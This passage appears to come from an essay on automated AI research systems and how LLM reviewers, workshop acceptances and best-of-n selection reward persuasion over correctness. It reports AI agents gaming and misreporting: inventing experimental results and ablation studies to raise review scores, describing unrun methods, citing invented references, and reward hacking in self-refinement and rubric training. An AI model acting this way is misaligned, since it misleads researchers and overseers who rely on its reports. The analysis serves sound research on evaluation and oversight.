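The Stanford score is therefore the better estimate of how good these papers are, but it isn't fully independent. Both reviewers are language models judging manuscripts, and Mueller found that such models share many of their errors. If both reward papers for looking thorough when they aren't, some of the gain that carried over to the Stanford reviewer could be illusory.

### The integrity audit

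Neither reviewer checks the code, so Nam and colleagues added an audit that does. It reruns the code to see whether it reproduces the reported scores, looks for violations of the task's rules, searches for invented references, and compares the method in the paper with the method in the code. All 49 audited papers from the final system had reproducible scores and method descriptions that matched their code. The audit found no rule violations and no invented references among 1,814.

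A version without the agents that correct such problems also produced only reproducible scores, so careful prompting was enough to make the numbers reproducible. But one of its 50 papers broke the rules, 11 described a method that differed from their code, and 19 of the 1,840 references were invented.

The correcting agents look for the same problems as the audit, so the perfect result partly shows that they did what they were built to do. Rerunning the code is the strongest check because it depends on a computer reproducing the number, not on a model's opinion of the paper. The method check is weaker because the writing agent changes the paper when it disagrees with the code. This makes the description accurate, but the method in the code may still be a poor way to test the idea.

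### CycleResearcher

CycleResearcher (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an older system that takes the last step on the list and trains its writer to score well with a reviewer model. Weng, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned both the writer and the reviewer from openly available language models. They trained the reviewer, CycleReviewer, on reviews of about 4,200 ICLR 2024 submissions, and the writer, in three sizes, on about 12,700 machine learning papers.

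Training then proceeds in rounds. The writer receives a list of references and produces three different papers from it. CycleReviewer scores all three. The paper with the highest score becomes the preferred example, y_w, and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected example, y_l. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ[ (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ] − λ log π(y_w|x)

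Here x is the reference list, π(y|x) is the probability that the writer produces paper y from it, and |y| is the paper's length. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, γ and λ are constants. The part in square brackets grows as the preferred paper becomes more probable than the rejected one, after an adjustment for length, and γ sets the target margin between them. The final term raises the preferred paper's absolute probability. Without this term, the text became repetitive and full of errors, and CycleReviewer's average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

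The reviewer affects the loss only by deciding which paper is y_w and which is y_l. Nothing in the formula refers to experiments, and Weng and colleagues ran none. They openly state that they had the writer make up its experimental results to save time. About results, then, the writer could learn only which invented ones CycleReviewer prefers. This makes CycleResearcher an unusually pure case of training for a review score, and a poor guide to systems that run their experiments.

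CycleReviewer gave papers by the smallest of the three writer models an average score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human-written preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. Preference training contributed only 0.24 points of that average. The average rose much more, to 7.02, when Weng and colleagues generated up to 100 papers and selected among them by score.

Human reviewers disagreed with that ranking. Three experts in language processing each read ten CycleResearcher papers that CycleReviewer had selected in this way and ten papers from The AI Scientist. They gave CycleResearcher 4.8 and The AI Scientist 3.6. ICLR's own reviewers had given 2024 submissions an average of 5.5, and accepted ones 6.4. CycleReviewer placed the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted work, while the experts' scores were 1.6 points below it. The experts had not scored the ICLR papers, so the second figure is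 rough, but they would have to be much stricter than ICLR's reviewers to explain the whole difference. They did agree with CycleReviewer that CycleResearcher's papers were better than The AI Scientist's.

Other automatic reviewers have also given CycleResearcher lower scores than its own reviewer did. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) had DeepReviewer rate six publicly available papers by the smallest writer. The average was 3.92, compared with 5.36 from CycleResearcher's own reviewer. The two averages come from different samples, and DeepReviewer may be stricter, so the difference doesn't measure how much the writer had learned to exploit its own reviewer.

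The AI Scientist's papers provide a rough baseline, because that system was not trained on CycleReviewer's preferences. Ten of them averaged 4.31 from CycleReviewer, and ten averaged 3.30 from DeepReviewer. That is a drop of about 1.0 points, compared with about 1.4 for CycleResearcher. Most of CycleResearcher's drop therefore seems to reflect DeepReviewer's strictness. The remaining 0.4 points or so could be an effect of training on CycleReviewer, but with samples this small they could also be chance. The 7.02 for selected papers and the experts' 4.8 are much better evidence of a problem.

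### Optimization that no component intends

Weng and colleagues deliberately made the reviewer's approval the goal of training. A pipeline can also end up optimizing for persuasion without being prompted to, just by following instructions that any careful human author follows, such as "make this clearer", "answer this comment" and "keep the best version".

Suppose the draft of the dropout paper reports that rising dropout helped in two runs out of three. The reviewer flags the main result as hard to follow, and the writing model is told to make it clearer. It opens with the average gain and moves the failed run to an appendix. The reviewer then flags the lack of a reason why the method should work on larger networks, and the writing model, told to answer the comment, adds a plausible paragraph of explanation. The score rises from 5 to 6, so the pipeline keeps the new version. Every statement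 in the paper may still be true, but the revisions have made it more convincing without adding evidence, and without any attempt to mislead.

Revision produces versions of the paper that differ in content and presentation, and selection keeps the changes that the reviewer rewards. Repeating the two steps moves the paper towards whatever the reviewer rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. A developer who inspects the prompts one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them, because the effect comes from running them together in a loop.

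Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed this without any training in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They took 23 college application essays and had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge. The judge scored and commented on an essay, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators scored the essays separately, using the same criteria. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores levelled off and dropped in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the judge and the annotators agreed that the essays kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the annotators saw either no progress after the first revision or a decline.

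The same model gave scores close to the human ones when it judged each essay alone, without the history of the exchange. The inflation therefore came from the loop and not simply from using a language model as judge. The inflation also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the model to misread the criteria in the same way in both roles. This suggests that research pipelines could easily guard against inflation by having a fresh reviewer score each draft without seeing the earlier drafts and comments.

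The experiment used application essays rather than research papers, and its models are now very old. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end. Stronger models may be less prone to the effect, but ScientistTwo's second review round shows a similar pattern with much newer models.

### When a comment leads to an experiment

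Peer review is supposed to change papers, so if a reviewer points out a missing experiment and the pipeline runs it, the higher score is deserved. For example, ScientistTwo had written a paper on TabHarmony, a method that adds extra features to a table of data before a pretrained model makes predictions from it. ScholarPeer's review included a question about whether the method worked with any model other than the one in the paper.

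The rebuttal agent adapted TabHarmony to a second model, TabPFN v2, and tested it on 50 datasets with five random seeds each. On 30 classification datasets, TabHarmony did better than the unmodified model on four, worse on two and about the same on 24. On 20 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, it did better on five, worse on three and about the same on 12. The average gains were tiny. Nam and colleagues reproduce the agent's report, which lists every dataset, including those where TabHarmony did worse. The comment therefore produced information that the first draft lacked.

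The same report concludes that the gains are "real and backbone-transferable", meaning they carry over to other models, but the results only weakly support this. Leaving out ties, TabHarmony won nine comparisons and lost five, and a fair coin lands heads at least nine times in 14 tosses about one time in five. A paper can report a genuine new experiment and still interpret its results too favourably.

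Whether a reviewer's comment improves the research depends largely on what the pipeline can do in response. ScientistTwo plans and runs new experiments before it revises the text, which CycleResearcher could not do. In Jr. AI Scientist, the writing agent revised its text after the experiments were over. Miyai and colleagues found that when the reviewer complained about missing ablation studies, the agent often invented them, which raised the review score.

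The acceptance rate from the Stanford reviewer, which is outside the loop, rose after ScientistTwo's first round. This suggests that the added experiments helped, but the round also rewrote the papers, and Nam and colleagues did not test a version that revised the text without running new experiments. Such a version would show how much of the gain came from the experiments. It would also take far less compute, so a developer who watches only the review score might prefer it.

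## What acceptance by human reviewers has shown

Human reviewers at a conference or workshop are held-out reviewers, and developers present their acceptance of a paper as some of the best evidence for a system. Yamada and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of The AI Scientist's work. They ran that test at an ICLR 2025 workshop and published the papers, most of the reviews and their own inspection of the code, so readers can compare what the reviewers approved with what the system had done.

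### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asked for papers on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. Its organisers and the ICLR leadership agreed to the experiment in advance, and a research ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. The team submitted three papers, all written by the template-free version of The AI Scientist, and tried no other venue. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed were AI-generated, but not which ones.

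One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed to do whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet settled whether venues should publish fully automated work. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, the last step at which they could have rejected the paper, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). Yamada and colleagues report that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. "Passed peer review" fairly describes the reviewers' scores, but the paper was never formally accepted.

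### What the successful paper claimed

The paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 can work out 3 × 2, but a neural network may only reproduce answers from its training examples.

The AI Scientist proposed to encourage this ability with an extra penalty during training. It used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running internal summary called the hidden state. If h_t is the hidden state after symbol t, and T is the number of symbols, the paper gives the training loss as

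L = L_main + λ · (1/(T − 1)) · Σ ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖²

L_main measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The second part penalises large jumps in the hidden state from one symbol to the next, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The networks were trained on 1,000 short arithmetic expressions and tested on 200 more, which the paper described as "not seen during training". Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. A stronger penalty reduced the jumps but did not raise accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. The paper concluded that enforcing compositional structure in this way may conflict with learning the task.

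The system had hypothesised that the penalty would help, and had planned to test it on standard benchmarks and machine translation as well as arithmetic. The final paper reported only the arithmetic experiments and presented the penalty's failure as its finding.

### What the team found in the code

Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper and its code themselves. The most serious problem they found was that the training and test expressions came from the same random generator and the code never removed duplicates. They regenerated the data ten times and report that, on average, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

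The true overlap was probably much larger. Each expression consists of two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator, so the two operators used in the team's check allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training examples miss a particular expression is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test expression should also have been in the training set. The 57% figure seems to come from counting repeated test expressions only once, since a random test set of 200 contains about 115 different expressions, or about 57% of the set. Even with all four operators, the overlap would be about 95%.

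The paper's main result is that the penalty does not help a network with unseen combinations. The test contained hardly any such combinations, so it gives almost no evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

The code also departed from the formula by applying the penalty to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols before the LSTM processes them. An embedding depends only on its symbol, so the penalty pushes the network to represent neighbouring symbols such as "3" and "+" more alike. That could easily make arithmetic harder, for reasons that have little to do with compositional structure.

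The paper wrongly stated in an appendix that adding an attention mechanism, which lets the network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made little difference, though the plot showed accuracy rising to 100%. When the team reran the experiment with numbers from 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and to 0% with the plain LSTM. The paper also cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM instead of its inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

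The workshop reviewers could not see the problems in the code. One praised "squeezing the hidden representations", which describes the formula in the paper but not the program that produced the results. The same reviewer suggested trying transformers because of their attention mechanism, apparently without noticing the attention experiment in the appendix. Another, who gave the paper a 6, chose a confidence level that the review form defines as meaning the reviewer is "quite likely" to have missed central parts of the paper.

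### The two rejected papers

The second paper studied how wrong labels in training data affect a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, brought only limited improvement. The code defined temperature scaling but never used it. The team suspects that the plan and the unused code led the writing model to treat the experiment as completed.

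Here the reviewers did notice a problem. One wrote that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, and another could not see how the results supported the main claim. They also complained about missing references and unreadable figures, and both scored the paper 3. They could object because the paper contained no results for the method, and they might have had nothing to object to if the writing model had also invented a plausible table of results.

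The third paper, on detecting crop pests in photographs, received scores of 3, 7 and 4 from its reviewers. It claimed to study "multi-dataset training", but the system had trained a separate model on each dataset. One reviewer found this part unclear. The reviewer who gave a 7 accepted the paper as rigorous because it reported several experiments. The paper also described a dataset of 25,126 images, but the experiments used only about 2,500.

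The team scored the papers too, once by the standard of a workshop and once by that of the main conference.

| Paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Workshop reviewers' scores | Team's workshop score | Team's conference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 | 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |
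| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 3 | 2 |

The team concluded that only the first paper deserved a place at a workshop, and that none of the three was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

In later tests by Miyai and colleagues, DeepReviewer, the review model trained on ICLR reviews, gave three AI Scientist-v2 papers an average score of 2.75. These were probably the three workshop submissions, since the tests used publicly available papers and Sakana AI had published its submissions. The low average is consistent with the workshop's verdict on the best paper, because it covers all three papers and reflects the main conference's standard. It is also almost identical to the 2.67 average of the team's own conference scores.

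The Automated Reviewer also rejected all three papers at first. After the team adjusted its prompt to a workshop's standard, the reviewer accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. That is encouraging, but three papers are too few to validate the new prompt.

### How much selection preceded the result

People intervened before review, though nobody edited the final manuscripts. The team chose among 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups to arrive at three papers. It also adapted the system's prompts to the workshop, and for the pest paper it downloaded a dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size.

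Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers without it, along with many weaker ones. This is a good answer to doubts that the AI wrote the papers, but the filtering still matters for estimating how often the system produces a paper worth accepting. The successful paper was one of 24 write-ups for its topic, and the reviewers' scores don't measure the quality of the other 23.

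The filtering also shows how hard these errors are to catch. One selection criterion was that the code correctly implemented the idea, yet in one chosen paper the code penalised the wrong quantity, and another paper reported on a method that had never been run. The people who selected the papers had the code and a reason to read it, but they found both problems only in a later, closer review.

Even for papers selected in this way, one success in three submissions gives a very imprecise estimate of the underlying success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so a typical batch of three would have had about two acceptances. Chance could easily explain the difference between two and one.

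The chance of at least one acceptance grows quickly with the number of submissions. If each paper has probability p of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, the chance of at least one acceptance is 49% with three papers and 89% with ten. The ICLR experiment handled this well by fixing the number of papers with the organisers, using a single venue and reporting both failures. An announcement of one acceptance is much harder to interpret if readers don't know how many papers the developer submitted.

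The workshop welcomed negative results, which probably helped as well. Sakana AI defends the choice of workshop by arguing, correctly, that science benefits when researchers publish their failures. But a bug or a poorly designed test often makes a promising idea look useless. A pipeline can therefore turn a faulty experiment into a suitable paper for such a workshop, and reviewers who see only the manuscript will struggle to tell whether the idea or the test was at fault.

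### Carl and Zochi

Two other companies reported acceptances in 2025. Autoscience submitted papers by its system Carl to the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025, which had lower requirements than a typical workshop. Sakana AI, a competitor, cites Autoscience's own report that people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language and corrected citations and formatting. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track was meant to be inclusive and accepted the papers. This is weaker evidence than the AI Scientist result because people did more of the writing and the reviewers were less convinced.

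Intology's system Zochi had a paper accepted at a much more selective venue, the main proceedings of ACL 2025, the leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 main-conference acceptances, or about 20%. In its announcement, reposted on the forum LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology calls Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review "independently" at a conference of this rank.

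Zochi's independence is open to dispute. Yamada and colleagues write that Intology itself described the work as a human-AI collaboration, in which people steered the experiments and made the figures. Yamada and colleagues are competitors too, and their comparison appears to concern Zochi's earlier workshop submissions, so people may have contributed more or less to the ACL paper. The acceptance shows that a paper with substantial AI involvement could meet the standard of a main conference by mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence of what a pipeline can do without human steering.

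### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, offers a much larger sample. The first author of every paper had to be an AI system that had done a substantial part of the work, though people could be co-authors. The organisers describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions.

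The organisers had tuned the models' instructions on past ICLR papers to bring the models' scores closer to human reviewers' scores. All three models used the same instructions, but the correlation between two models' scores averaged only 0.48, and the models' average scores also differed widely.

| LLM reviewer | Average score, all papers | Mean absolute difference from the expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
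| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

GPT-5's and Claude's scores were typically about one point away from the expert's. This doesn't show that they could pick out the best papers, since a reviewer that gave every paper the same middling score might come just as close. Gemini's scores were far off. In one review, Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results.

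Gemini's figure also suggests that the experts gave the shortlisted papers much lower scores than the three models that had selected them. The maximum score was 6, so if Gemini scored nearly every paper higher than the experts did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. The three models had given each of these papers an average of at least 4.0.

Bianchi and colleagues also asked authors how much of the work AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of the complete submissions but 14.9% of the accepted papers, and the organisers suggest that better work tended to involve more human input. The evidence for this is weak. The percentages imply acceptance rates of about 12% for the almost fully automated papers and about 21% for the others, but only about seven papers in the first group were accepted, so chance could explain the gap. Papers in which AI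 did most of the work at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%).

Agents4Science shows that people can find worthwhile papers among AI-led submissions. An economics professor, for example, judged the results of a paper on simulated job markets to be well supported. But the human experts saw only the papers the models had shortlisted, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected. The final decisions also drew on the models' reviews, so an acceptance was a less independent human judgement than the scores at the ICLR workshop.

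### What blind review can detect

Blind review prevents reviewers from favouring or penalising a paper because of who wrote it, which makes the ICLR experiment a fair comparison between the AI's manuscripts and those of human authors. However, blinding does not give reviewers more information about the research. Reviewers at the ICLR workshop caught a missing result, an unclear argument and an unreadable figure, but reviewers cannot see duplicates in a dataset or a penalty applied to the wrong quantity.

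Reviewers also miss errors they could find from the manuscript alone. A nonexistent reference is one of the easiest to check, since a search will usually settle the matter, but human reviewers often skip this check. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, identified about 300 papers with hallucinated references at conferences of the ACL, which runs the main meetings on language processing. Half were at EMNLP 2025, which accepted more than 100 of the papers. At Agents4Science, an automatic search flagged at least one suspicious reference in more than half of the complete submissions, though some of those flags may be false alarms.

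These systems were also good early on at producing manuscripts that looked like research papers. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes an outside test of the original 2024 version. The system produced seven manuscripts, and its own reviewer recommended rejecting all of them. The evaluators still thought them plausible enough that editors and conference chairs might not immediately recognise them as AI-generated.

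An acceptance is a held-out test, mainly of whether a manuscript persuades people. It is still better evidence than a score from an in-loop reviewer, and persuading experts takes some substance. The ICLR workshop reviewers rejected two papers whose claims had too little visible support, and the paper they liked had a clear question and a simple experiment. But when the flaw is in the code, reviewers may not be able to tell an incorrect paper from a correct one.

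Human authors make the same mistakes, reviewers seldom run their code either, and a workshop acceptance never certified that a result was true. But a reviewer can reasonably assume more about a person's unchecked work than about a pipeline's. A researcher who wrote the arithmetic experiment would probably have looked at the data at some point, and would have to answer for the result if a colleague failed to reproduce it. In an unattended pipeline, the reviewer may be the first person to examine the work. Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content of their system's papers at face value, and recommend treating the papers as hints of ideas worth following up.

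## Why choosing the highest score can favour persuasion

People chose the successful ICLR workshop paper from 24 write-ups on its topic, and they had access to the code. A pipeline that writes hundreds of papers a week needs a less laborious method, and the obvious one is to keep whichever paper the LLM reviewer scores highest. Even an unbiased reviewer will overrate the winner, by an amount that can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

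### The best of 100 papers

Suppose a paper's review score S is the sum of its quality Q and the reviewer's error E. Across the pipeline's papers, Q and E each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are independent, so the reviewer is as likely to overrate a bad paper as a good one.

The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning paper therefore has an expected score of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55.

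Quality and error vary equally and count equally towards the score, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner's expected quality and expected error are both 1.77. More generally, if the error has standard deviation σ, quality accounts for an average share of 1/(1 + σ²) of the winner's score, and the winner's expected quality is 2.51/√(1 + σ²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation between score and quality | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Quality's share of the score |
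|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 10% |

The share of a winner's lead that comes from quality is the square of the correlation between score and quality. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, report a rank correlation of 0.57 between their LLM reviewer's scores and the average human rating of ICLR papers. As a rough estimate for current reviewers, quality would account for about a third of a winner's lead if human ratings measured quality perfectly.

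In this model, choosing the highest-scoring paper raises expected quality. With σ = 1, the winner's expected quality is 1.09 when the pipeline writes 10 papers, 1.77 when it writes 100 and 2.29 when it writes 1,000, compared with 0 for a paper picked at random. Random error makes the winning score a misleading measure of quality, but selection can lower expected quality only if the errors have some further structure.

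### Where a point is cheapest

Revision, unlike selection, changes the papers, and some changes take much less time than others. Suppose the score is C + P, where C is the reviewer's credit for correctness and P the credit for presentation. The dropout paper could gain a point of C if the pipeline repeated the experiment on a second dataset with ten random seeds, which might take 40 hours of computing. It could also gain a point of P from a better introduction, which a model can write in two minutes. A loop that revises the paper until it reaches a threshold will mostly raise the score by increasing P.

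Rewarding presentation makes the research worse when presentation and correctness compete, for example for a computing budget or a page limit, or when leaving out an awkward result makes the paper clearer. If omitting a failed run from the paper gains one point for presentation and loses half a point for correctness, the total rises by half a point and the pipeline keeps the change. A better introduction, by contrast, does not make the research worse.

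You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model this choice. An author puts a share e of their effort into getting things right and the rest into looking good. Reviewers verify a paper with probability q and otherwise rely on appearances. The author's expected score is

f(e) + (1 − q) · γ · (1 − e)

Here f(e) is what careful work adds to the score, with diminishing returns, and γ is how much each unit of polish adds when nobody verifies. The author does best where one more unit of careful work adds as much as one more unit of polish, which is where f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. If a unit of polish adds more than even the first unit of careful work, the best choice is e = 0.

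For example, let f(e) = 2e − e². If γ = 1 and nobody verifies anything, the author still spends half their effort on correctness. If γ = 3, perhaps because a language model has made polishing easy, the author spends none unless reviewers verify more than a third of papers. The model is crude, since writing a result up clearly often exposes a mistake in it. It also assumes that the author calculates how to divide their effort, but a revision loop can arrive at the same division by keeping whichever version scores better.

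### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting for a proxy can break its link with the goal.

The best-of-100 calculation is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. This affects every imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as probably the easiest form to deal with, because someone who knows the size of the error can discount the score accordingly. If σ = 1, for example, a developer would halve the winner's lead.

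Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the link between score and quality. Among ordinary ICLR submissions, papers with more ablation studies may well be more thorough. But a pipeline could produce a paper with sixty ablation tables, none of which tests the main claim. A reviewer validated on ordinary submissions might score this paper very highly, and the validation would not be evidence that the score was accurate.

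Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy directly and the goal does not change with it. Careful researchers tend to report error bars, so papers with error bars are more often right. If a developer tells the pipeline to include error bars, its papers will have them, but the research will be no more careful. At worst, the pipeline makes up the error bars from a single run.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. An author who knows which LLM reviewer a conference uses could generate fifty versions of a paper and submit the one it scores highest. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the incentive itself causes the problem. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training a writing model on a reviewer's scores is similar, because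 the developer creates the incentive to write whatever the reviewer scores highly.

The four often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, scoring each paper several times reduces regressional Goodhart but does nothing about invented error bars.

### Rare but very large errors

The largest errors can matter more than the typical error. Suppose that Q and E are as before, but that one paper in 100 also gets ten extra points for something unrelated to its quality, such as a style of argument that the reviewer overrates. Any such paper outscores all the ordinary ones. With 10 papers, the winner's expected quality is 0.99, only slightly below the earlier 1.09. Increasing the number of papers to 100 lowers it to 0.77, because there is now a 63% chance that at least one has the bonus. With 1,000 papers it rises to about 1.07, because around ten have the bonus and the better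 ones among them tend to win, but without the bonus it would be 2.29.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more general results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring candidates shrinks very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which makes large errors more common, the correlation reaches zero and further selection is useless. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, which makes huge errors more common still, the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm. In that case, by their rule of thumb, even a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal does not justify choosing fewer than the top 14% of candidates.

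A review score cannot go above 10, so its errors cannot be arbitrarily large. But if most of a pipeline's papers deserve a 3 or a 4, an undeserved 9 has much the same effect as an arbitrarily large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the errors of several reward models, networks trained to predict how much people would like a text, and found no sign of thick tails. This is mildly reassuring, though grading a whole paper is a different task.

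### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise against a proxy before the true objective suffers. Having people measure the true objective thousands of times would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

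They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, using best-of-n selection in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself to make it more likely to produce answers the proxy rates highly. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model and the optimized one. It is zero if both give every possible answer the same probability, and it grows as the optimized model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

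- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model's average is 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The constant α sets how much the gold score initially rises per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that rate shrinks as d grows. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

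The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about n = 150. At n = 1,000 the gold score is only 5% below its peak, and losing the whole gain takes about 24 million candidates. A developer who picks the best of a few hundred papers may therefore lose little, if the proxy is reasonably good. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain is lost. Distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

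Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Normally distributed random error cannot explain the fall. They prove that with such error the expected gold score must keep rising with the proxy score, as it does in the best-of-100 example. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. To their surprise, a larger language model did not make it worse.

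*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. CycleResearcher was trained with a method of this kind. But all these experiments used short answers and models that are now old. The gold model was also related to the proxies, so any errors they shared went unnoticed.

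### Recent experiments with LLM judges

More recent work studies training against a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually their weighted share of the total. These studies use tasks such as answering medical questions rather than writing papers, but an LLM reviewer with a review form works similarly.

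In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also had a panel of three much stronger models from different developers grade the answers, without using those grades in training. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

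A better judge did not solve the whole problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the rubrics, its three models preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than all the ways an answer could mislead.

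*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal in medicine. Training raised a model's score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on held-out criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same evaluator, which had no part in the training, graded both, so the difference comes from the criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 cases to see how the reward changed. Naming a medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit the key recommendation and make up the lost points by naming items without analysing them.

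The researchers then grouped related criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This raised the physicians' measure to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but the measure was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A review form could group criteria in the same way, so that a clear method section earns no points if the code uses a different method. The reversal did not occur on writing and dialogue tasks, where held-out judges preferred the trained model.

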